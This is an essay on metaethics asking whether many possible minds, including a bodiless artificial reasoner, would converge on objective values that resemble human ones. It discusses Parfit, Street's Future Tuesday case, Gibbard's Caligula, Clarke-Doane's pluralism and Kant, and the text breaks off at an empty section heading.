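# Would many possible minds arrive at the same objective values, and would those values resemble human ones?

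## What the question asks and which claims the answer depends on

Moral realism is the view that some claims about value are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know. Some realists also hold that value is part of the universe itself, so very different minds would reach nearly the same values if they reasoned well. Suppose a mind has no body, was never a child, and has never had a mate or anyone who depended on it. If it reasoned well for a very long time about what is worth pursuing, it might come to value something close to kindness and the relief of suffering, as many people do. It might instead reach values that no human has thought of, keep the aims it started with, or find nothing worth pursuing.

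### The terms

Philosophers use "moral realism" for more than one view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), a realist holds that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true, but need not hold that the facts are independent of human thought. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this "minimal" realism and uses "robust" realism for the view that adds objectivity. On the robust view, if slavery is wrong, it was wrong even in societies where everyone approved of it. Inferring from moral realism that very different minds would agree on values requires the robust kind, because values that rest on human practices give a mind outside those practices no reason to adopt them.

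A claim is stance-independent if it is true whatever any person, culture or other mind believes or wants. A diamond consists of carbon even if everybody thinks otherwise, but its price would fall if everybody came to think it worth less. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, argues that agreement doesn't make an action right, just as it doesn't make a bomb safe. Cuneo, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, counts hypothetical attitudes as stances, so a fact that holds only because some ideal observer would approve is not stance-independent. A stance-independent moral claim can still depend on facts about minds. Whether an act is cruel depends on the pain it causes and the intention behind it, which are both mental, and a realist can accept that while denying that the act's wrongness depends on anybody's opinion of it.

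A final value is something people value for its own sake, as most of us value the company of friends. Money has instrumental value, because of what it buys. Agreement about instrumental values can hide disagreement about final ones, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives health as an example. People who think well-being consists in pleasure and people who think it consists in getting what one wants both favour good health, though neither view treats health as good in itself. With enough power to pursue their aims, the two groups would pursue different lives. The first group's ideal might be a life of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy.

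Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging something good or required necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, gives an everyday example. We expect a person who judges meat-eating wrong to avoid meat, and if she shows no inclination to, we doubt that she meant it. Externalists accept that judgement and motivation usually go together but deny that they must.

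### Five claims in a chain

Getting from realism to a shared set of recognisably human values takes five claims, each of which presupposes those above it.

1. Existence: there are objective values.
2. Access: minds can come to know those values by reasoning or experience.
3. Motivation: knowing the values moves a mind to pursue them.
4. Breadth: many possible minds meet these conditions, not only minds like ours. (Possible minds are all the thinking systems that could exist, whether they evolved, somebody designed them, or they never come into being.)
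5. Match: the values that these minds find largely agree with human values.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines a shorter argument, taken from Häggström, about an artificial intelligence far superior to human beings in intellect. If there are objective moral truths, if such a system would know them, and if internalism is correct, then it seems that the system must have some motivation to act morally. The argument covers the existence of moral truths, access to them and motivation to act on them, for one kind of mind.

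The first claim the answer depends on is that objective moral facts exist. On a view like the philosopher J. L. Mackie's, people who call an act wrong mean to report an objective fact, but there are no such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) compares moral talk, on this view, to talk of unicorns. If the view is right, two minds could reason forever without error and still hold different values, and neither would have missed a moral fact.

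Objective values might exist but be impossible to discover, like the exact number of leaves on a particular tree on a particular morning a million years ago, which no amount of thought will now recover. The anti-realism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realism does not itself imply that anyone can know the facts about value. Realism is also hard to reconcile with such knowledge, because everybody can be wrong about facts that depend on nobody's opinion. Another difficulty, which goes back to David Hume, is that facts about how things are do not yield a conclusion about how they ought to be without a moral premise. The bodiless mind could therefore know all of physics and still lack the premise it needs. Realists answer that non-biological facts alone do not yield a biological conclusion either, and nobody infers that biology is impossible. The answer is fair, but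 it does not supply the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles that come nearest to commanding general assent, such as that one ought to treat people with respect, are so abstract that they could hardly support the full range of moral claims by themselves.

A professor of ethics might give sound moral advice and publish excellent papers, yet feel no inclination to do what she recommends. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Externalists see no difficulty with this case. Internalists reply that she is not really making moral judgements, and that she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong. Dung argues that this reply changes very little. The professor still has her theoretical grasp of the subject and still does not act on it, and the internalist has only declined to call her state of mind a "moral judgement".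 The chain now breaks at access instead of motivation, because a person who makes no genuine moral judgements can hardly count as knowing the values.

Internalism may also provide less motivation than the chain needs. Mackie read Plato as claiming that knowledge of the Good overrides every contrary inclination. Contemporary philosophers uniformly reject that claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation. Most internalists claim only that moral judgments bring some motivation, which other desires can outweigh, and many expect even that only in agents who are rational or psychologically normal. A strange enough mind might not meet that condition. A mind may also prefer not to find out whether a moral belief is true if it foresees that the belief would lead it to act against its own interests, a possibility that Forethought raises about people. In a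 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The figures do not show how many hold both views, and Dung thinks that being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist.

Breadth would fail if, for example, only someone who has had a friend could see what is good about friendship. Humans would then have access to that value, and what they know would move them, but the mind in the opening example would never have the experience it needs.

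Match can fail even if all the earlier claims hold. Suppose that every reasoning mind discovers a single final value, the understanding of mathematical structure, and eagerly adopts it. The minds would converge completely, but hardly any human concern would survive. Romance and the love of one's children would turn out to be parochial values, meaning values that a mind holds because of its particular history or biology. Forethought thinks that if some form of realism is true, the correct ethical view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. Its reasoning is that facts that do not depend on what people want need not be close to what they want. This means that a match is not guaranteed, but it does not show that the gap is wide.

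Mismatch can also arise without disagreement. The anti-realism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that different castes have different duties and that this is an objective fact about the universe. If duties instead varied by kind of mind, a human parent and a bodiless reasoner could accept exactly the same moral truths, including that parents owe care to their children, and still lead lives with almost nothing in common.

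Each claim depends on the earlier ones, so someone can be fairly confident in each and still have little confidence in all of them together. Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But if a later claim is false, that is not evidence against realism. Minds could also agree without objective values, since creatures that face similar problems can learn similar habits even if there are no moral facts to discover.

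### Where in the universe the values would be

Mackie described Plato's Form of the Good, an eternal reality outside any mind, as a "structural element in the fabric of the world". Few realists now mean anything so literal. When someone says that values are in the structure of the universe, at least five things could be meant:

- Moral truths are like those of mathematics, and a mind can work them out by thought alone.
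- Certain principles are requirements of rational agency, so that anything that acts for reasons has already committed itself to them, whatever else it wants.
- Value lies in the felt quality of experience, as Harris, the author of *The Moral Landscape*, holds when he rests morality on the well-being and suffering of conscious minds.
- Value follows regularities of social interaction, in that cooperation and lasting bonds are good wherever agents have to live with one another.
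- The cosmos has a purpose, and things are good so far as they serve it.

The choice among these affects which minds could find the values. A solitary mind that feels nothing can do arithmetic, but it cannot suffer and has nobody to cooperate with. The appeal to rational agency also complicates the definition of realism, because many who make it are constructivists, who think that moral truths express commitments agents already have and do not exist apart from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many realists regard this as a change of subject, while others count some versions of it as realism. Whether a bodiless mind would share the values depends less on that label than on which agents have the commitments. If every agent had them, agreement could be very wide even without any stance-independent fact behind it.

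### Counting possible minds

The breadth claim is about "many possible minds", a phrase with no definite meaning until we specify how to count them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a mind, and 50 of them lead to a certain value. If we count designs, 5% of possible minds share that value. But if evolution mostly produces those 50, so that 90 of every 100 minds that ever exist have one of them, then at least 90% of actual minds share it. Both figures are correct. In a real example of this pattern from Forethought, a tiny fraction of possible genomes codes for an animal with working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because natural selection favoured it.

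Even the count by design depends on what counts as a separate design. If each of the 50 designs comes in 20 versions that differ only in memory size, and each of the other 950 comes in one, the share rises from 5% to about 51%, though nothing morally relevant has changed. With infinitely many designs, the share also depends on the order in which they are listed. For example, even numbers make up half of the whole numbers in their usual order, but only a third if the list runs 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once in the reordered list.

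The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about which minds are possible, and we may be able to infer little from it about which minds are common. Anyone who argues that most minds would share a value, or that almost none would, needs to describe the process that produces those minds.

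### Convergence as evidence and as prediction

Convergence means that different minds end with the same or similar values after reasoning from different starting points. Philosophers predict convergence from realism because, if there are values to find and minds can find them, well-placed reasoners should come to agree, as the realist Derek Parfit expected of people in ideal conditions. Philosophers also treat a failure to converge as evidence against the combination of realism and access (the claim that minds can find these values), so a realist can keep realism by giving up access. She can also attribute the disagreement to bad information or self-interest, or say that the parties are using the same words for different things. Forethought suggests that a reader who finds realism a confused idea can set it aside and ask only whether aliens and AIs would reach the same ethical views as humans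 in the right conditions, or whether agreement requires similar starting points.

The other use starts from agreement and argues back to realism. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the agreement would have been without objective values. Suppose the agreement had a 60% chance of arising if there are objective values and a 40% chance if there are none. Someone who began at even odds should then become 60% confident in realism. If the two chances were equal, the agreement should not change her confidence.

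Existing agreement among people is weak evidence by this measure, because many other things could have produced it. Forethought offers several rival explanations for the spread of liberal values over the last few centuries: a single wave of change that could easily have gone another way, the economic advantages of such values in industrial societies, and the pressure to conform that comes with trade and the wish to avoid war. For example, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to diverge. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way each of them went, and this is almost no evidence of where they would be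 after a hundred miles.

Agreement between minds with no common ancestry and no contact would be much harder to explain away. Nobody has observed such agreement, and imagining it is no substitute, because whoever imagines a mind decides what it concludes. Predicting it is no substitute either. Someone who believes in objective values because ideal reasoners would agree, and believes they would agree because there are objective values, has given no reason for either belief.

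## Parfit's claim that ideal reasoners would agree, and the consistent eccentric

Two people who have never met can both discover that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. The result's prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so the list was incomplete. The proof works for anyone who can follow it, whatever their body or upbringing, and the bodiless mind could find it too.

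Some moral realists, including the British philosopher Derek Parfit, think that the basic truths about value are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise, and that minds could come to know them by reflection alone. In *Normativity*, Parfit treats claims about what matters as objective, necessary truths, and Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, reports Parfit's view that pain would be bad in any possible world. If so, nobody has to investigate the actual world to learn that pain is bad, and a mind's origins should make no difference to what it finds when it reflects.

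The comparison also helps with the worry about where moral facts could be. Most people who accept the proof about primes do not think numbers exist in some place. Parfit likewise thought a realist could accept moral truths without believing that anything extra exists.

But a proof persuades only someone who accepts its premises. Mathematicians can state their premises exactly and check each step. No realist has proved that anyone's suffering matters from premises that a mind doubting this would already accept. Realists therefore need some other reason to expect agreement.

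### The ideal conditions

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what they have reason to do if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same moral concepts, understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and were free of distorting influences. Failure to meet each condition explains some of the disagreement we see. In an example from Forethought, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences, so better information might end their dispute. Self-interest can also distort judgment, as when a landowner's rental income influences his opinion of a land tax more than any argument does.

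These conditions do not explain why moral philosophers disagree. Philosophers who have spent their lives on the subject know the arguments, and it's hard to believe that self-interest distorts what they think about lying. According to Baumann, Parfit feared that this kind of disagreement might threaten the view that anything matters. He responded by trying to show that three rival traditions agree once each is in its best form. Kantians hold that we should follow principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Consequentialists judge by outcomes, and contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject.

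Parfit's argument starts from the Kantian test, which a principle passes if everyone could rationally will its general acceptance. He thought that everyone has reason to want the outcomes that are impartially best, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh this one. So everyone could rationally will the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, which are the principles of rule consequentialism. Parfit also thought that only these principles pass the test, and that nobody could reasonably reject them. He compared Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

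Parfit's argument depends heavily on the premise about impartial reasons. A mother who can save either her own child or five strangers may have reasons to save her child that are at least as strong as her impartial ones, and if they are stronger, she could not rationally will the principle that makes things go best. Baumann notes that members of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view and gets agreement only by favouring one of the others. It is also unclear how much the traditions disagreed to begin with. The London Review of Books' review of *On What Matters* points out that Kant's formulas do not obviously exclude utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being. Many philosophers, though, think those formulas explain why it would be wrong to kill a young man for his organs, however many people need them.

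Baumann accepts the agreement that Parfit predicts but argues that it is not enough. Even if the best Kantian and consequentialist theories gave the same verdict on every act, their defenders would disagree about why a given lie is wrong. The consequentialist would point to its results, and the Kantian would say that nobody could will a world in which everyone lied like that. Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar case, in which two incompatible theories fit all the same evidence, and some use it to argue against realism about what the theories describe. The objection matters even more for final values than for verdicts, because the consequentialist values good outcomes for their own sake and the Kantian may value respect for persons, even if they never disagree about what to do.

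The ideal conditions may also make the claim impossible to refute. *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?* says Parfit has to show that everyone who seems to disagree with him either lacks the concepts needed to disagree or does not really accept their own view. Mackie apparently belongs to the first group, as does Bernard Williams, who tied reasons to an agent's own motives. It is reasonable to doubt a test that such careful philosophers can fail merely by disagreeing with Parfit.

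Michael Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is about what reasoners would want. Smith calls an agent fully rational if she has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires coherent and unified. On his view, if there is a reason to keep a promise in some situation, then all fully rational agents would want people in that situation to keep it. Smith accepted that if such agents would not converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind he had in mind. He was somewhat encouraged that moral argument often brings people to agree.

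This difference affects the motivation claim. Parfit distinguishes the force of a reason from its power to motivate anyone, so his ideal reasoners might all believe that they should relieve suffering while some had no desire to. Smith's ideal reasoners could not differ in this way, because they agree about what to want. But showing that all rational agents would share desires is harder than showing that they would share beliefs, and Smith's claim is false if even one fully rational agent could want something different.

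### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) had already described a man whose preferences seem irrational even though he makes no factual mistake. He cares equally about the quality of his experiences at every point in his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anybody. He has no superstition about the day, and knows that an injury will hurt just as much then as on a Monday.

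Suppose that on Sunday a clinic offers him a procedure either on Monday, with a pain of 2 on some scale, or on Tuesday, with a pain of 80. He doesn't care then about the Tuesday pain, so he compares 2 with 0 and books Tuesday. So far he is consistent, because he ranks his options by how much pain they contain on days other than Tuesday, and anyone could follow that rule without contradicting himself.

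His preference reverses when Monday ends. Tuesday is no longer in the future, so the pain of 80 now counts as 80. If the clinic offers to move the procedure to Wednesday, when it would hurt at 30, he will gladly accept. On Monday he would have refused, because he was then comparing 30 with 0. He might have paid the clinic £50 on Monday to make the Tuesday booking final. If the clinic will release him on Tuesday for another £50, he pays that too, and ends up £100 poorer with a Wednesday procedure he could have had for nothing. If he had foreseen this, he would have kept the first £50, but he still could not have carried out his plan to have the procedure on Tuesday.

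He could make his preferences consistent in two ways. He could drop the exception and count Tuesday pain fully on every day of the week. He would then book Monday and suffer a pain of 2. Or he could extend the exception, so that Tuesday pain counts for nothing even on Tuesday. He would then book Tuesday, turn down the Wednesday offer whenever the clinic makes it, and never pay to undo his decision. Consistency gives him no reason to prefer either repair, although the second leaves him with forty times as much pain.

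The philosopher Sharon Street defended someone like the second man in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Her character, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain before, during and after it. Every Tuesday he becomes calm and detached, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. He feels the pain, but it does not distress him. Street argues that when we picture this in detail, Indy no longer seems obviously irrational.

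*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy is responding to a real change in what pain is like for him, not to the day itself. If he were in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. To test whether the day itself matters to him, we have to imagine experiences that feel the same on both days. Suppose a machine can give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached from the pain, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he wants to suffer less and was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems just as irrational as the man in Parfit's original example.

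I think this is right about Indy, and it weakens Street's attempt to make the example look innocent. But it does not show that a man who chooses the machine on Tuesday is incoherent, because he can make that choice on every day of the week and refuse every trade that would leave him worse off by his own standards. His mistake seems to be ignoring that agony gives anyone a reason to avoid it, whatever day it falls on. Nearly everyone finds that obvious, but it is a claim about value, and the man can deny it without contradicting anything else he believes.

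Scientists prefer simple hypotheses to ones with odd exceptions because they are trying to find out what is true. A goal is not a guess about what is true, so their preference does not show that a rational agent should prefer simple goals, or that he is irrational because his exception is arbitrary. If arbitrary exceptions did make people irrational, a good deal of ordinary human concern would be irrational too. Parfit noticed that most of us would rather have had a long and painful operation yesterday than have a short one still to come, which is also a preference about when pain happens. A parent who cares more about her own daughter than about the girl next door makes an exception for one child out of about two billion. If reason removed every exception of that kind, the best reasoners might agree with one another but have very little in common with us.

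### Caligula

Indy harms nobody else, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only ultimate aim is to make other people suffer, and whose aims and beliefs are perfectly coherent. This Caligula knows exactly what torture is like for his victims, which is partly why he chooses it. He has no hidden kindness that an argument could appeal to. Further reflection would only confirm his plans, and any new facts he learned would just help him carry them out.

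Street, who calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, accepts that this Caligula has no reason to stop. On her view, an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its starting values, so what matters to it could have been different. (Her separate argument about evolution concerns how humans came by their starting values.) The rest of us still have every reason to stop him. Street thinks her conclusion is easier to accept once we see how unlike any real person he would be. Real sadists usually want other things too, such as admiration and safety, and we can appeal to those desires when we argue with them.

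A realist can answer that coherence doesn't guarantee truth. Someone who believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old can make that belief consistent with everything else he thinks by supposing that God made the rocks look old, but he is still wrong. Caligula may likewise be wrong that his victims' pain is worth producing, and the pain gives him a decisive reason to stop even if he never recognises it. I find this a convincing defence of the existence claim. If there are stance-independent truths about value, I would not expect coherence alone to be enough to find them.

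The answer is much less useful to someone who expects convergence. If Caligula can reflect forever without discovering his mistake, then good reasoning does not lead every mind to the truth about value. Parfit could reply that Caligula's cruelty is a distorting influence, so he does not meet the ideal conditions. But we would need a way to identify distorting influences without first knowing which conclusions are correct. We can do this with the landowner, because people tend to misjudge questions in which they have money at stake, including non-moral ones. We have no similar evidence against Caligula, whose judgement is excellent on every other subject.

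Smith has a similar difficulty. If full rationality requires only true beliefs and coherent desires, Caligula seems to have it, so fully rational agents would not all want the same things. If it also requires caring about what is worth caring about, Caligula is not fully rational, but then the convergence follows from the definition rather than being a discovery about reasoning. Smith can reply that nobody has shown Caligula's desires to be as coherent as Gibbard supposes, since a two-line description leaves out a great deal. Perhaps a mind could not coherently justify concern for its own aims while giving everyone else's suffering a positive value, but it is difficult to say where the incoherence would lie.

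Caligula would refute the claim that every rational mind would agree, but the weaker claim that many would agree could still be true. His case, like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is about which minds are possible and doesn't show how common they are.

### Too many moral facts

The comparison with the young-Earth believer assumes that there is one set of facts about value for Caligula to be wrong about. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, uses mathematics to question that assumption. Suppose two straight lines cross a third, and the angles they make with it on one side add up to less than 180°. Euclid's parallel postulate says the two lines must eventually meet, but in hyperbolic geometry they need not. If either geometry is consistent, so is the other. Clarke-Doane writes in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that someone who asks which answer is right in pure mathematics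 will learn only which kind of line she was talking about. Which geometry describes physical space is a different question. A mind that consistently denied Euclid's postulate would not be mistaken, because it would be describing other lines, which are just as real as Euclid's if mathematical objects are real at all.

He calls this view pluralism and thinks a case can be made for extending it to much of mathematics. If there were only one true theory of sets, mathematicians could easily have adopted a different one without running into a contradiction, and their beliefs would have been systematically false. It would then be hard to explain how they know that they picked the right one. If there are many kinds of set-like object, each consistent theory describes one of them, which makes mathematical knowledge easier to explain. But pluralism also weakens the analogy with ethics, because two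 minds could both reason perfectly about lines and still accept different sentences about them if they began with different concepts.

Now suppose there are many moral concepts too, and that each applies to something. Another community uses a word we might translate as "ought*", which guides its members' conduct as "ought" guides ours but often leads to the opposite verdict. Say that in some situation we ought to kill one person to save five, and ought* not to. With lines, once we know what is true of each kind and say which kind we mean, nothing interesting is left to decide. In the moral case, we still have to decide whether to kill the one person. Clarke-Doane concludes that even knowing all the moral facts would not settle what to do.

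Clarke-Doane supports this with a principle from logic. If a conclusion follows from one premise, it still follows when we add another. So if the fact that we ought to kill the one settled what to do, it would still settle it after we added that we ought* not to. But once we have both facts, we have to choose between them, so the first fact never settled what to do. Clarke-Doane admits that the logical rule does not strictly apply, because a decision is not a proposition. Ordinary deliberation does not follow the rule either. My promise to meet someone may settle that I should leave now, until I learn that my neighbour's house is on fire.

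Eklund (2020) raises a better objection in *The Normative Pluriverse*. We can define "ought+" so that it agrees with "ought" except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. Such a property exists, but no sensible person who sees a blind man waiting at a crossing on a Thursday wonders whether to follow ought or ought+. The existence of a rival is therefore not enough to unsettle anyone's deliberation, and we can answer "but what ought I to do?" in the ordinary way. Eklund still thinks pluralism can raise a serious problem if the rivals have the same special standing as "ought", whatever that standing turns out to be.

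McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, write that many philosophers have in mind an authoritative standard, one that would settle what someone really and truly should do in a way that the rules of chess or a social club do not. Whether such a standard exists is controversial. A realist might say that "ought" has this authority because it corresponds to a natural division in reality and "ought*" does not. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) replies that this leaves the problem unsolved, because we can still ask whether to follow the more natural property, and if the answer is that we ought to, we can ask whether we ought* to.

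Shamik Dasgupta, a philosopher at Berkeley, raises the same difficulty for attempts to single out privileged properties. He argues that there are so many candidate standards, each with its own facts about what it requires, that nothing makes one of them the standard to follow. He concludes that questions about what to do and what to value have no right or wrong answers. Clarke-Doane, less drastically, thinks we can still settle what to do, but by making a decision rather than discovering a further fact.

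I doubt that either of them has shown that no standard is privileged. It is very hard to believe that a rule requiring agony and a rule forbidding it are equally good guides to life, and a realist may be more certain that they aren't than of any premise about properties. But if pluralism is true, we and the bodiless mind could converge on every fact and still spend our lives working against each other. It might learn everything about our "ought", as a Euclidean geometer can learn hyperbolic geometry, and we might learn everything about its "ought*". To get from shared knowledge to shared aims, the realist needs a single standard with authority over both of us and a reason to think we would both recognise it.

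### How far people agree when they reflect

Humans should be an easy case for the convergence claim, because they share a biology and most of a history and can talk to one another. If reflection doesn't lead them to agree with each other, it's difficult to see why it would lead them to agree with the bodiless mind.

Some disagreement would surely shrink, including disputes about facts and, as Forethought mentions, disagreement that rests on errors a person recognises as soon as someone points them out. The rest may persist only because moral philosophy is too hard for us. Bostrom compared our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, who can barely do it at all. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections, starting from different places and each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, but it still does not expect most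 people to reach the same views. Two people who make no mistakes of fact or logic may still begin with different convictions and different ideas of how to reflect, and nothing guarantees that these differences will cancel out.

People also may not want to follow reflection wherever it leads. Politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner might suspect that after enough reflection she would see no justification for putting her partner before a stranger, but buy it anyway. Forethought distinguishes a person who wants to help the poor, and happens to think this is best, from one who wants to do whatever is best. If both converged on the truth and learned that something else was best, the second would change course, but the first might keep helping the poor.

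Agreement on instrumental values such as health could also end. Two people with different final values might both want to cure the easily curable diseases first and then end extreme poverty, but much further down their lists of priorities, the best future by one person's standards may rule out the best by the other's.

The history of moral change gives the convergence claim some support. The World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries over several decades, finds that societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values as they industrialise, and then place more weight on self-expression. But we judge that change by the values it produced in us. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, might be less impressed. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had gone on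 having at least four children each, and most of those people would presumably be glad to be alive. Many past reforms also came about because the people who were suffering organised and protested, which the around 200 million chickens that humans kill each day cannot do.

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, is a more encouraging example. Around 1800 he was arguing for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, legal tolerance of homosexuality and the protection of animals. He started from the idea that everyone's happiness counts, and reached conclusions that most of his contemporaries rejected and many people now accept. This is roughly what we should expect if careful reflection tends to lead people to the same values. However, Bentham influenced the people who later agreed with him, so their agreement is not independent evidence, and we remember him partly because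 so many of his views were later accepted.

If the most careful reasoners all ended up with the same values, some people would count that as moral realism by definition, because they can make no sense of a moral truth that everyone would miss even in ideal conditions. A robust realist would reject that definition but still find the agreement impressive, though she would want to know how the reasoners were chosen. If the group included only people who already thought that morality must be impartial, their agreement on impartial views would be unsurprising. The reasoners might also agree because, as members of one species, they have the same subjective values. And what seems self-evident changes over time, so a group that began reflecting in the seventeenth century might have settled on different values. The agreement would be much stronger evidence of objective values if it persisted despite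 large changes in who took part and how they reflected.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the expectation of agreement. Most of them are researchers at Google DeepMind, and the paper is about how to design AI systems for societies that disagree. "Axiom of Rational Convergence" is their name for the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at one correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, because one can adopt or drop either assumption and keep the rest of one's theory.

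As evidence, Leibo and colleagues point to some disagreements that persist despite more education, information or time to think. Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. Some cultures think a fair share is an equal one, while others go by need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues add that we learn our moral rules from other people without knowing what most of those rules are for. People punish breaches of important and silly rules in much the same way, so a person examining her own convictions may be unable to tell which ones other cultures could share. They conclude that societies hold together through courts, customs and compromise, and do not need agreement on values.

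That is probably true of societies, and it is sensible advice for anyone designing a machine that has to deal with all of them. It has less bearing on what ideal reasoners would believe. Leibo and colleagues say that whether human conversation eventually moves towards truth is a question to study empirically, which fits badly with treating convergence as an axiom we are free to drop. The disagreements they cite are also between people who remain loyal to their communities and have had only one lifetime to think. Parfit would rightly say that such people are far from meeting his conditions, but for the same reason nobody can point to people who met the conditions and agreed.

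## Kant's moral law for all rational beings

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that the moral law applies to every being that can act for reasons, and that a moral argument doesn't need to appeal to kindness. On his view, Gibbard's Caligula is under the moral law because he can act for reasons, even though he has no kindness.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that if we have an obligation not to lie, then so do all other rational beings, because a moral obligation doesn't depend on the particular nature of whoever has it. If lying were wrong only because most people feel sympathy for anyone they deceive, a man without sympathy would be free to lie, and hardly anybody believes that he is. Kant concludes that philosophers should work out the basic principle of ethics without any facts about human nature, and use those facts only when they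 apply the principle to people. He compares this to the division between pure and applied mathematics.

### The inhabitants of other planets

Kant had been thinking about non-human reasoners for thirty years. According to *Kant's wager* (Losch, 2016), he firmly believed that other worlds were inhabited. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he argued that thinking depends on the body, and that the bodies of creatures far from the sun must consist of lighter and more flexible matter. He therefore placed humans about halfway between the slower thinkers of Mercury and the faster, clearer thinkers of Saturn. As further evidence, he noted that day and night on Jupiter together last only ten hours. A human would hardly have time to sleep, dress and eat before dark, so Jupiter would suit much quicker creatures.

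Kant also wondered whether anyone on the other planets sins. Inhabitants of the outer planets might be too wise to sin, and those of the inner planets might have too little control over their bodies to be responsible for what they do. Then only Earth, and perhaps Mars, would have creatures who can see what is right and still be tempted to do wrong. His physics was wrong, and he admitted that nobody could prove any of this.

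The *Groundwork* covers a similar range of cases without the astronomy. A being without reason has no duties. A being whose will is perfectly good always wants to do what is right, so it makes no sense to tell it that it ought to. Humans are in between, since they can recognise what the moral law requires and still want something else.

*Kant's Aliens* (Clark 2026) discusses Kant's claim, in his late lectures on anthropology, that we can't describe the character of the human species because we have never met a second rational species to compare ourselves with. Kant still claimed to know what binds every rational being, on the grounds that he had derived the moral law from the concept of a rational being, as a geometer can prove something about all triangles without inspecting them all. His argument therefore works only if that concept really contains the law.

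### From acting on principles to the universal law

A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. Kant thought that only rational beings can act on their idea of a law, and he called this ability a will. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad acts on a principle, roughly that one should carry an umbrella when rain is likely. Kant called the principle a person acts on a maxim.

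Most practical principles apply only to people who want a certain result. For example, if you want to bisect a line with a compass, you should draw arcs from both ends. The aim can be good or bad, since a poisoner needs exact instructions as much as a doctor does. Kant called such principles hypothetical imperatives, and they stop applying to anyone who gives up the aim. A moral requirement would have to be a categorical imperative, which applies whatever a person wants.

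Such a requirement can't be to pursue wealth or fame, because it would then apply only to people who wanted those things. Kant argued that if we leave out everything anyone might happen to want, we are left with only the idea of a law that holds for everyone without exception. The categorical imperative can therefore require only that our maxims be fit to serve as laws of this kind. This gives the formula of universal law: act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will everyone to act on.

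That last step needs more argument. An egoist can agree that a law must hold for everyone and propose that everyone should pursue their own advantage, without wanting other people to do so. A shopkeeper may believe that her rival has every reason to undercut her prices and still hope that he won't. To rule out egoism, Kant has to show that a rational agent must be able to will that others act on her maxim, not just accept that they would have reason to.

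Kant knew that he had so far shown only what the moral law would be if there were one. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, he tries to show that rational beings really are bound by it. He argues that when a being judges that it has a reason to do something, it can't at the same time regard this judgement as the effect of an outside force. It has to regard itself as the author of the judgement, and in that sense as free. A free will is not random, so it must follow some law, but if the law came from outside, the will would not be free. A free will must therefore give itself a law, which Kant identifies with the categorical imperative.

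Kant conceded that his argument looks circular, because we seem to infer that we are free from our having moral duties, and that we have moral duties from our being free. He answered by distinguishing between how we appear, subject to causes like everything else in nature, and how we are in ourselves. A mind would have to accept much of Kant's metaphysics to be persuaded by this.

### A false promise

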